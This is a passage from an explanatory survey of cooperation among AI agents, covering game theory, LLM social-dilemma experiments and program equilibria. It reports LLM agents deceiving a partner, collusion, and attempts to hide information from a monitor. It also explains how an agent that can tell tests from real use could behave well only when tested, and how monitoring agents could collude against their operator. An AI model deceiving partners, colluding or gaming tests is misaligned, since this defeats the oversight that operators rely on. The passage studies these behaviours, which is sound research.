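A mediator is a third party that acts for the players who delegate their choice to it. Suppose it announces that it will hold back for both states if both delegate, but will arm on behalf of a state that delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 0 by arming on its own. If B does not delegate, the mediator arms for A, so A gets what it would have got by arming itself. Delegating is thus never worse than arming and is sometimes better. But both states must hand over control of their weapons and trust the mediator to keep to its announced plan. Programs that can read each other's code may make the mediator unnecessary, as a later section explains.

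A contract changes the payoffs by attaching payments to actions. Suppose both states sign one that requires a state that arms alone to pay the other 2. The lone armer's payoff falls from 3 to 1, and the other state's rises from −1 to 1. If the other state holds back, a state now gets 2 from holding back and 1 from arming. If the other state arms, it gets 1 from holding back and 0 from arming. Holding back is therefore the dominant action, as it would be with any payment above 1. But someone has to enforce the contract, and the players need a means of payment that both value. Rival states often have no enforcer, while two firms' purchasing agents could use an escrow account.

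Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four mechanisms can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and reputation, the proof requires a high enough chance of another round, and for reputation it also requires the longer records. The bad outcome remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, because a state gains nothing by being the only one to delegate, offer to sign or hold back.

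These mechanisms also don't protect outsiders. Two retailers could use the same kind of contract to penalize each other for cutting prices. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could support collusion and recommend using them with caution.

### How LLM agents behave

Early evidence suggested that language models could not manage even a simple shared resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource such as a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent, but if the stock falls below 5 tons it never recovers.

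Most of the 15 models in the study exhausted the resource almost at once. Each model had only 15 runs, five in each of three settings. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full 12 months in 8 runs (53.3%), one more than Claude 3 Opus. When a newcomer with purely selfish instructions joined four established GPT-4o agents, survival fell to 5 of 15 runs. Letting agents talk reduced overuse by 21%.

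Agents did significantly better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the prompt's wording, which includes the exact catch above which the stock would shrink. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from agents not having to calculate that limit themselves. All these models are now old, so their failures are poor evidence about current ones.

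Tewolde and colleagues tested the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) and Qwen3-30B, along with the older GPT-4o for comparison. They told each model to maximise its own points and matched the models in every combination in four dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the repeated versions, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models saw the last three rounds. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves, then voted on them. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if all players defect and 1 is the payoff if all cooperate.

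| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with past partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost always. The mechanisms made a large difference, and under every mechanism with a figure in the last column, cooperation became nearly complete once better-performing models displaced the others. That fits the earlier calculation. With this study's Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and an 80% chance of another round, grim trigger can take over from a starting share of just over a quarter. But the population contained only these six models, and none was built to exploit the others. Enforcement was also perfect, which favours mediation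 and contracts.

Repeated play produced much less cooperation when partners changed, even though in theory reputation can sustain it just as well. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the last round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so there was little reason to build a good reputation. More information slightly reduced cooperation, and so did a higher chance of future rounds, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

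Other models have erred towards cooperation. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested five small open models and found that several cooperated more than 80% of the time when partners changed, compared with 28.5% for people. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The weakness of reputation in *CoopEval* is therefore best read as a finding about fairly capable models told to maximise their own points. Many commercial agents will probably be given similar instructions.

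Mixed groups have another problem that repetition may not fix. In the ten-round games in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, and the resulting payoff gaps lasted throughout.

The wording of a situation can matter as much as its payoffs. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn entries in a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, each with the structure of one of six simple games. In one scenario, a defence minister and a rival each choose whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each of fifteen models played every scenario once against a copy of itself. The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases, but in only 47% of Prisoner's Dilemmas and 57% of stag hunts. When different models played each other, the rate was 6 percentage points lower on average.

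Individual models differed widely from these averages. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the cooperative action 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2% of the time. In the stag hunts, where cooperation requires no sacrifice if the partner also cooperates, Gemini 3 Flash scored 85% and GPT-5.2 only 31%. Tewolde and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 struggled with the stag hunt, so its low score is less likely to be due to how one benchmark words its stories.

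When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the Prisoner's Dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models chose defection, the equilibrium action, about 91% of the time. This largely reconciles their results with the near-total defection in *CoopEval*, where the models also saw an abstract game. It also means that a model that behaves well in a vivid scenario about weapons may not behave well as an agent that receives the same decision as a table of costs and revenues.

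The same study tried five mechanisms on six models by adding a description of each to the prompt. A mediator that privately recommended an action to each player raised the share of best outcomes from 62% to about 93%. Contracts added only 3 percentage points, although they had worked best in *CoopEval*, probably because the term means different things in the two studies. In *CoopEval*, the models agreed on payments that changed what each action was worth, whereas the prompt in *GT-HarmBench* described a binding agreement about what the players would do.

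Such a description can do harm in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight at each other. Each driver would rather go straight if the other swerves, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. Adding contracts raised the crash rate from 6% to 38%, and adding non-binding messages raised it to 26%. When models learned from the prompt that the other driver would swerve, they often went straight, which would have been the best reply if the other driver had not been reasoning the same way.

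## What a simulation of many agents can show

What a simulation shows depends heavily on how researchers set it up, as the conflicting results on contracts suggest. To judge a simulation's results, we need to know what the researchers put into the model by hand and what came out of it.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that can be studied with every kind of model. Five AI services share a server that can supply 20 units of computing power per round, and each requests between 2 and 8 units. If the requests total 20 or less, each service gets what it requested. If they total more, the server multiplies each request by (20/total)². When all five services request 4 units, each gets 4, but when all five request 8, each gets only 8 × (20/40)² = 2.

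### Four ways to model one problem

The most transparent model is a game solved on paper, because anyone can check the working. The analyst supplies the actions, the payoffs and the assumption that each player maximises its own payoff, then derives the equilibrium. If four services ask for 4 units, the fifth gets 4 by doing the same and 8 × (20/24)² ≈ 5.6 by asking for 8. Asking for 8 is best whatever the others request, so in the only equilibrium all five ask for 8 and get 2 each. But *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) points out that analysts can write down a complete game only for artificial settings, such as card games, or for highly simplified versions of real ones. The conclusions then depend on what the analysts left out.

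An evolutionary model calculates how the shares of different strategies in a population change over time, without assuming that agents choose rationally. The analyst supplies a list of fixed strategies, their payoffs, their starting shares and a rule for how the shares change, such as replicator dynamics. If some services always ask for 4 and others always ask for 8, those asking for 8 earn more in any mixture and take over, while the average supply falls to 2. A strategy that isn't on the list, such as asking for 4 until another service asks for more, can't appear.

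Agents trained by reinforcement learning can discover strategies that researchers did not list in advance. Researchers supply the environment, the reward and the learning algorithm. Wellman and colleagues note that some standard learning algorithms are formally related to replicator dynamics, which links the two approaches. But a trained neural network comes with no explanation of its behaviour, so researchers have to work one out by experiment.

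In a simulation with LLM agents, researchers write the rules and a prompt, but the agents' behavior also depends on what the model learned from human text, including bargaining customs and ideas of fairness. The output includes messages and stated reasons as well as actions. Huang and colleagues ran the server problem with LLM agents under three prompts, with three runs of five rounds for each. The agents overloaded the server under every prompt, though less severely when the prompt put the server's limit ahead of the agent's own results. The solved game explains why agents are tempted to ask for too much, but it is much harder to explain why a change of wording weakens that temptation, even with the agents' messages available.

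### Building a game out of simulations

A simulation can produce almost any outcome if its agents may behave in any way. Empirical game-theoretic analysis narrows the possibilities by using the simulator to fill in an ordinary payoff table, which analysts then solve.

Wellman and colleagues illustrate the method with three bidders competing for three goods in a series of auctions. The highest bidder wins each good and pays its own bid. There are far too many possible bidding strategies to test them all, so the analyst starts with a few. Here, each bidder offers 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next good would add to the value of its winnings so far.

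The next step is to simulate each combination of strategies. Three bidders with three strategies make 27 combinations, but only 10 are distinct if it doesn't matter which bidder is which. Ten bidders with ten strategies would make 92,378 distinct combinations. Wellman and colleagues simulated each of the 10 three-bidder combinations 10,000 times and averaged the payoffs. The table gives one bidder's average payoff when the other two use the same strategy.

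| Other two bidders | Bid 30% | Bid 50% | Bid 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bid 30% | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| Both bid 50% | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| Both bid 70% | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

Everyone bidding 30% is an equilibrium, because switching alone lowers a bidder's payoff from 51.5 to 44.2 or 28.9. If everyone bids 70%, a bidder gains 7.9 by switching to 50%, so that is not an equilibrium. If everyone bids 50%, a bidder gains only 0.1 by switching to 30%, and a little sampling noise could reverse that. The table leaves out the seller, who presumably does worst in the 30% equilibrium.

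The analyst then adds strategies and repeats the process. When Wellman and colleagues simulated a bid of 40%, a bidder that tried it alone against two 30% bidders got 50.5, so the equilibrium survived, though a bid of 20% might still break it. *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (2013), a case study of a network routing protocol, recommends starting with the most salient strategies and using each round of results to choose what to add. The double oracle method chooses additions systematically, by searching the full range of strategies for each player's best reply to the current equilibrium. If no player can do better by switching to such a reply, the equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. Since 2017, researchers have often used reinforcement learning for the search.

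An analyst who adds strategies one at a time can move further from the answer before reaching it. Suppose strategies 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 2 and 3 points whatever the partner does. Strategy 4 earns 4, 6 and 8 points against them and 4 against itself. If the analyst adds the strategies in numerical order, both players use the newest one in equilibrium at each stage. But a player who knew about strategy 4 could gain 3 points by deviating from the first equilibrium, 4 from the second and 5 from the third. The gain falls to zero only when strategy 4 is added. A simulated society of AI agents may likewise look stable only because no agent in it has tried the strategy that would disrupt it.

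For LLM agents, a strategy can be a choice of model or prompt. Tewolde and colleagues in effect ran one cycle of this method with six models as the strategies. Adding a seventh model might have changed which of the six survived.

### When the data can't identify an equilibrium

Suppose that in a simulation of the two retailers' agents, each agent earns an average profit of 2.0 per run when both keep prices high, and an agent that undercuts alone earns an average of 2.2. The estimated gain from undercutting is 0.2. Each average comes from 50 runs, and the standard deviation of profit across those runs is 1.5.

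The standard error of an average is its typical distance from the true value, here 1.5/√50 ≈ 0.21. The gain is the difference between two such averages, so its standard error is √(0.21² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.3. A 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.2 ± 1.96 × 0.3, or roughly −0.39 to 0.79. High prices are an equilibrium if the true gain is zero or negative and no other deviation is profitable, but not if the true gain is positive. The interval includes both positive and negative values, so the data don't settle whether high prices are an equilibrium.

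The simulations do support the weaker conclusion that high prices are probably an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.8, meaning that no player can gain more than 0.8 by changing its own strategy alone. An analyst who needs a more precise answer must run many more simulations, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of their number. With 450 runs per average instead of 50, the standard error would be 0.1. If the estimate stayed at 0.2, the confidence interval would then just exclude zero.

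Testing many deviations makes false alarms more likely. If ten alternatives all earned as much as the high price, and each was run 50 times, the best of them would look about 0.3 better on average by luck.

Wellman and colleagues show how to measure this uncertainty by resampling. They simulated each cell of the payoff table for a small two-bidder auction 20 times and found the equilibrium. They then drew 20 payoffs at random, with repeats allowed, from each cell's results and recalculated how much a bidder could gain by deviating from that equilibrium. Over 50 redraws, the gain averaged 0.24, and 95% of the values were below 0.72. This auction was simple enough to solve exactly, and the true gain was 0.01. The equilibrium was therefore nearly perfect, but 20 simulations per cell were not enough to show this without the exact solution.

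### Fifteen simulated failures

Huang and colleagues ran fewer simulations, mostly between three and ten per condition. They built 15 scenarios to see whether groups of two to eleven LLM agents would reproduce failures familiar from human organisations without being told to. They fixed the rules of each environment, decided in advance what would count as a failure, and usually varied one feature at a time. The table gives six of the results.

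| Scenario | Conditions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Three sellers keep prices high | Plain prompt; advice to value long-term returns; that advice plus a patient persona | 1 of 5; 0 of 5; 3 of 5 runs |
| A clinical team follows a biased senior doctor | Doctor's experience not mentioned; mentioned | 0 of 10; 10 of 10 runs |
| A news team accepts a popular false story | Seven agents with popular sources, three with expert ones | 6 of 10 runs |
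| A drone misreports what it sees | One condition | 72 of 128 reports |
| A warehouse agent leaves its role | GPT-4o mini; Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 10; 9 of 10 runs |
| Two agents hide a number from a monitor | GPT-4o mini only | 0 of 10 runs |

Each seller had a unit cost of 10 and posted a price in each of ten rounds, and the seller with the lowest price made the sale. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusion if prices gradually rose or stayed at 15 or above. They call this tacit collusion, but the sellers could message one another, and strictly tacit collusion involves no messages. Their formal definition also requires that a seller would lose by undercutting because the others would retaliate, but the experiment measured only prices. The effect of the persona is also uncertain, because even if the two prompts with advice were equally likely to produce collusion, all three collusive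 runs would fall under the same prompt about one time in six.

In the drone scenario, one drone saw the map and passed targets and their values to a partner that couldn't check them. The first drone was told to maximise the team's score first and its own second. It misreported values in every run, most often by swapping 1s and 2s so that its partner took the poorer target. In the example run that Huang and colleagues print, the pair still collected the highest possible total every round, so the lies took points from the partner without lowering the team's score, as the instructions rewarded. This is good evidence that a model will deceive a partner when the scoring rewards deception, but weaker evidence that the deception harms the joint task.

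Another scenario shows that how bad a failure looks depends on what it is compared with. Agents A, B and C queued for one processor, and each had a job with a 6-hour stage and a 4-hour stage. Only 20 hours were cheap. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. When this was free, A and C tended to promote each other and both finish their jobs, while B failed to complete its own. Huang and colleagues call this monopolisation. But if the agents had taken turns, their first stages would have used 18 of the cheap hours, and none could have afforded a second stage. The alliance hurt B, but it completed two jobs instead of none. A fee of $80 per promotion made the alliance temporary, so the scenario shows how one rule can affect whether a coalition lasts.

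### Checks before trusting a result

Before drawing conclusions about how agents interact, researchers should check that one agent can do the task alone. Suppose a seller with no rivals has a unit cost of 10 and sells 20 − p units at price p. Its profit is (p − 10)(20 − p), which is largest at a price of 15. If an agent can't find a price close to 15, its prices in a market with rivals may reflect poor arithmetic more than strategy. The same doubt applies to Piatti and colleagues' fishing simulation, where agents did better when the prompt included the sustainable catch.

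Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o asked for clarification of ambiguous travel or trading requests when it worked alone, but never when it was the front end of a team of agents. They attribute the change to the team. But the front-end agent read the request before any other agent had acted, so its role prompt seems a more likely cause than interaction with the other agents. Testing a lone agent with the same role prompt would help to separate the two causes.

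The training data of language models probably includes many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model may repeat the textbook answer without working it out. To check, researchers can rename and reorder the actions, then change the payoffs so that a different action is best. A model that is reasoning about the game should change its choice when the payoffs change, but not when only the names or order do.

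Researchers should vary prompts in the same way. In the clinical scenario, the note about the senior doctor's experience raised errors from none to ten out of ten, even though it included a warning that authorities can be wrong. That gap is too large to be luck, but repeated runs of one prompt show only how much a model's answers to that prompt vary. To support a general claim about deference, researchers would need to test many cases and many wordings of the note, and should report how much the results differ between them.

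Short simulations can end before cooperation forms or breaks down, and knowing which round is last changes the agents' incentives. Longer games that end at a random round avoid both problems. Researchers can also force one agent to deviate midway and see whether the others retaliate, a test the pricing experiment lacked.

Copies of one model share habits, so they may coordinate in ways that agents from rival companies would not. Researchers can test for this by mixing models within a group, and can repeat the experiment with different models to see whether the result is specific to one of them. In the warehouse scenario, a packing agent lost points while idle and could earn some by doing a colleague's job. Its prompt named its role but did not tell it to stick to that role. Gemini 2.5 Flash took the other job in nine runs out of ten, and GPT-4o mini in none, so a study of either model alone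 would have been badly misleading. For the same reason, GPT-4o mini's failure to hide a number from the monitor is weak evidence of what stronger models could do.

Changing an experiment can also change how its results are measured. In a negotiation over a cultural festival, the agent that summarised the talks also scored how close the parties were to agreement. When Huang and colleagues told it to suggest compromises, scores rose above the threshold for agreement in all three runs. The compromises may well have helped, but the new instructions could also have led the agent to give higher scores for the same progress. Using a separate judge that isn't told which condition it is scoring would remove this doubt.

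If an agent recognises that it is in a test, it might behave better than usual because it expects someone to grade it, or worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Researchers can look for signs of suspicion in its reasoning and compare obviously artificial versions of a scenario with realistic ones. The best check is to compare simulated behaviour with records of agents in real use. Hammond and colleagues call for such studies, along with more open-ended simulations.

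### Mechanisms and forecasts

Even a simulation that passes all these checks uses today's models, so a sceptic can reasonably object that it can't forecast a world of far stronger systems, especially when two existing models behave as differently as the warehouse agents did.

The usual defence of simulations is that they test mechanisms, such as whether a rule change has a certain effect. Wellman and colleagues describe an early example from a trading competition in which software agents ran simulated computer manufacturers and bought far too many parts. To test whether a higher storage charge would stop this, researchers estimated the equilibrium at several charge levels. Purchases fell as the charge rose, but no reasonable charge solved the problem. The organisers could learn from this that they needed another remedy, without forecasting the winner or prices.

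This reply is convincing when the effect comes from the payoffs. In the server problem, asking for 8 units is better for each service whatever the others do, and a more capable agent with the same goal would have at least as much reason to do it. The reply is less convincing when the effect comes from a model's habits, such as deference to a senior doctor, because the next round of training might remove them. Repeating a simulation with successively stronger models helps to distinguish the two cases, and an effect that persists or grows is a better guide to future systems than one that fades.

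Stronger systems may also find strategies that no simulated agent tried, so a safeguard that holds in a simulation may still fail against them. The result is more reliable when simulated agents do get around a safeguard, because stronger systems could probably do the same.

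## Cooperation between agents that can inspect each other

The mechanisms described so far need a next round, a record of past behaviour or a third party. Software allows another approach, because one program can read another before either acts. Suppose the two rival states decide only once whether to arm, and each leaves the decision to a program that receives the other program's source code. This creates a new game in which each state's move is the program it submits. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so neither state gains by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004.

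### Programs that cooperate with their copies

The simplest cooperative program compares the code it receives with its own. It holds back if the two match character for character and arms if they don't. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. If both states submit it, both hold back and get 2. If B submits anything else, A's program arms, so B gets 0 by arming and −1 by holding back. B therefore does worse by switching, and the same is true of A if it switches instead. Cooperation is stable even though the states play only once and have signed no agreement.

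The dominance argument fails here because B's choice of program causally affects A's action. For the same reason, the case for cooperation doesn't need the disputed reasoning about near-copies.

However, CliqueBot is very brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one copy's code makes two CliqueBots defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the program works. Two states that hired different programmers would almost certainly end up armed. A state could give its program a list of acceptable partners, but someone would have to find all the suitable programs in advance and check that each would cooperate in return.

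### Programs that look for a proof

A more flexible program would predict what the other program will do. It could do this by simulating the other program, but if the other program does the same, each simulation starts another one and neither program ever reaches a decision.

Barasz and colleagues use mathematical proof instead. Their FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which searches only proofs up to a fixed length.

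This program cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate, so no opponent can exploit it as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, provided the limit on proof length is high enough. This result is less obvious, since each copy cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and both copies would defect.

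The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. According to the theorem, the system can then prove the statement. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can prove this from the programs' code, so by the theorem it can also prove that both programs cooperate. Both programs find that proof and cooperate.

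The argument for the theorem is short. Let S be the sentence "if S has a proof, both programs cooperate".

1. Suppose S has a proof. The programs can check that proof, and S together with the fact that it has a proof implies that both cooperate.
2. This gives the programs a proof of cooperation, so they cooperate.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is exactly what S claims, so the steps amount to a proof of S.
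4. S therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

The same logic can also lead to mutual defection. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. It looks friendlier than DupocBot because it cooperates by default, but two copies of it each prove that the other will defect, so both defect. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions adopt rules more like DupocBot's before revealing their inner workings.

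Earlier work left open what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles this for one proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, so the two must take opposite actions against each other. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, so DupocBot must defect while CupodBot cooperates.

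Duclaux and colleagues also correct an example from the earlier paper, about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect". Critch and colleagues expected this program to cooperate with one that always cooperates, but it defects against everyone. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the program will defect if it can prove that it will defect. Löb's theorem implies that it can prove this. Specialists misjudged a program of a few lines, so the designers of larger programs should not rely on intuition either.

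### Simulation with a random stop

Simulation can work if something eventually stops it. In Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 approach, a program cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends with probability 1. With ε = 0.05, the chain has 20 runs on average, each nested inside the previous one. The innermost run cooperates and every run above it copies that choice, so both programs always cooperate.

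As before, holding back costs a state 1 point and gives its rival 3. If A uses this program and B's program holds back with probability q, A's holds back with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. B's expected payoff is

3(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

With ε = 0.05, this is 0.15 + 1.85q. B does best by always holding back, which earns 2, while always arming earns 0.15. Oesterheld argued that simulation needs less computation than proof search. Critch and colleagues reply that a program can try the most promising proofs first and finish almost at once if the first one is right.

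Like repeated games, games between readable programs have many equilibria. In one, both states submit programs that always arm. In another, B always holds back and A does so only two-thirds of the time, which gives A about 2.33 and B only 1. Barasz and colleagues note that in games with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot turn the problem into one of coordination or bargaining without solving it. Programs that read each other can also make conflict less damaging through safe Pareto improvements, which the next section explains.

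### When agents know only how similar they are

Agents rarely have full access to each other's code. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) that one number can be enough for cooperation, if it credibly measures how similarly the two agents make the decision at hand. In their example, each principal chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the measured difference between the agents is no greater than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

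This example adds 1 point to all of the two states' payoffs, which doesn't affect their incentives. If both states set their thresholds at 1, the measured difference never exceeds 1, so both always hold back and get 2. Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.8 so that it arms more often. The gap between the thresholds is now 0.2. A's agent holds back only when its error is at most 0.6, which happens 60% of the time, and B's agent holds back only when its error is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. A's expected payoff is 3 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.8. A gains 0.4 points by arming more often but loses 0.6 because B also arms more often.

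With a suitable measure of difference, such signals can support every cooperative outcome that full access to the code can. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, under some further conditions, the best equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma is unique and treats both sides equally, which leaves less to bargain over. But agents may not find this equilibrium. Neural networks trained against each other from random starting settings generally ended in mutual defection. Networks that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation.

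Similarity could also matter without any such signal if agents reason about it directly. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) analyses agents that give a weight b to the possibility that the other will choose as they do. In the states' game, holding back becomes the better choice when b is above 1/3. In the stag hunt, the equilibrium in which both hunt hare disappears when b is above 0.6. Removing the bad equilibrium is an advantage over repetition and contracts, which leave it in place, but this approach again relies on the disputed reasoning about near-copies.

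### Eight programs with partial knowledge

Duclaux and colleagues study how cooperation depends on how much agents know about each other. They use eight programs and the same payoffs as in the states' game. The table shows what each program earns against a copy of itself and against DupocBot when both players can read each other's code.

| Program | Rule | Against a copy | Against DupocBot |
|---|---|---|---|
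| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | Always defects | 0 | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the other would do to CooperateBot | 2 | 2 |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the other would do to DefectBot | 0 | −1* |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the other would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 0 | 0 |
| EBot | Defects if the other would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the other would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it | 2 | −1* |
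| DupocBot | Defects unless it proves the other will cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it proves the other will defect | 0 | −1 |

\* Depends on an unresolved question about the length of proofs.

No program earns more than 2 against DupocBot, so it is an equilibrium for both players to choose DupocBot. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. Duclaux and colleagues also ran replicator dynamics from 1,000 random starting populations, and all of them reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived alongside DupocBot. A population of only CooperateBots would be vulnerable to DefectBot, which earns 3 against CooperateBot.

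To model partial transparency, the researchers replace the other program's code with a belief that assigns a probability to each of the eight programs. They build these beliefs in two ways, spreading probability either over programs that behave like the true opponent or over programs with similar code. The transparency level is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so a level of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.44 bits.

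Each program then adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a minimum called the caution parameter. Suppose DupocBot assigns a 60% probability to facing another DupocBot, 25% to TitForTatBot and 15% to DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, which total 85%, so it cooperates if its caution parameter is 80% and defects if it is 90%.

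Duclaux and colleagues raised transparency in steps of 0.01. The table gives the lowest level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it, although mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, populations nearly always end in mutual defection. In a few narrow ranges they cycle instead, cooperating about a fifth of the time.

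Some of this sharpness comes from the design. A program's total changes smoothly as transparency rises, but its action flips when the total crosses its caution level, which is the same for all eight programs. A population with varied caution levels would probably change more gradually. The thresholds depend on what the agents learn as well as how much. At a caution level of 0.6, information about code produces cooperation sooner than information about behaviour, and at 0.8 the order is reversed.

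### What the threshold depends on

The results also depend on which programs are included. When the researchers repeated the full-transparency analysis with other sets, all populations still reached full cooperation with seven and twelve programs, but only 97.5% did with ten. The set of ten included a program that cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage because the program cooperates with it too. The partial-transparency thresholds come only from the original eight programs, so a different set could change them.

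A more serious limitation is that nobody knows whether DupocBot can prove that DBot will cooperate with it. DBot cooperates with programs that defect against DefectBot, and DupocBot defects against DefectBot because it searches for a proof that DefectBot will cooperate and doesn't find one. To prove that DBot will cooperate, DupocBot must therefore prove that this search fails, and the proof must fit within the same length limit as the search. Whether this is possible is tied to an open problem in logic about the length of the shortest proof, within a proof system, that the system contains no short contradictions.

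Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main results that the proof doesn't fit. If it does fit, DupocBot cooperates with both DBot and EBot, and they cooperate with it. With full transparency, 959 of 1,000 populations then reach full cooperation, so that result barely changes. With partial transparency, full cooperation still appears when transparency is high, but at the higher levels of caution it also appears in separate ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold. The finding that high transparency supports cooperation is therefore much more reliable than the jump between 0.47 and 0.48.

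### Changes that nobody else can see

Duclaux and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't depend on the eight programs. They say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes any action the first player chooses. If both players can do this, pure program equilibria, in which neither player picks its program at random, have exactly the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the original game, so transparency adds no new ones.

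To see why, suppose both states' programs hold back in equilibrium. A could switch to a program that arms but gives B's program the same information as before. B's program would still hold back, so A would get 3 instead of 2. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium.

In the states' game, one player who can deviate undetectably is enough to prevent such cooperation. If only A can make hidden changes, A arms in every pure equilibrium. B would then get −1 by holding back, and it can guarantee itself at least 0 by always arming, so B arms too, even if its program is fully open to inspection.

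The result applies to black-box testing, in which a tester sees only how an agent responds to chosen inputs. Suppose B checks A's agent on 300 scenarios drawn at random from those it will face. If the agent breaks the agreement in 1% of scenarios, B has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, but that chance falls to about 0.03% if the agent breaks it in one scenario in a million. And if the agent can tell tests from real decisions, it can comply in every test and still arm when the decision is real. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters bad behaviour only if agents can't distinguish real inputs from test inputs.

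### Good for whom?

These results are encouraging for two states trying to avoid an arms race. They suggest that the states should reveal more about how their agents make decisions, and should worry about any part of an agent that inspectors can't see.

Duclaux and colleagues consider a different case, in which a company uses two AI agents to check each other and each gains by reporting the other's misconduct. If both agents would still rather that neither reported, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means staying silent. By the same calculation, agents that know more about each other are better able to collude against the company. Hidden changes also become useful to the company, because silence is harder to sustain when an agent can secretly report the other. The two retailers are in the same position, and shoppers benefit if either agent can secretly undercut the other.

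As with repetition and contracts, whether more transparency is desirable depends on whose interests the payoff table leaves out. A later section considers limiting what agents know about each other as a remedy for collusion.

### How far neural networks fit the theory

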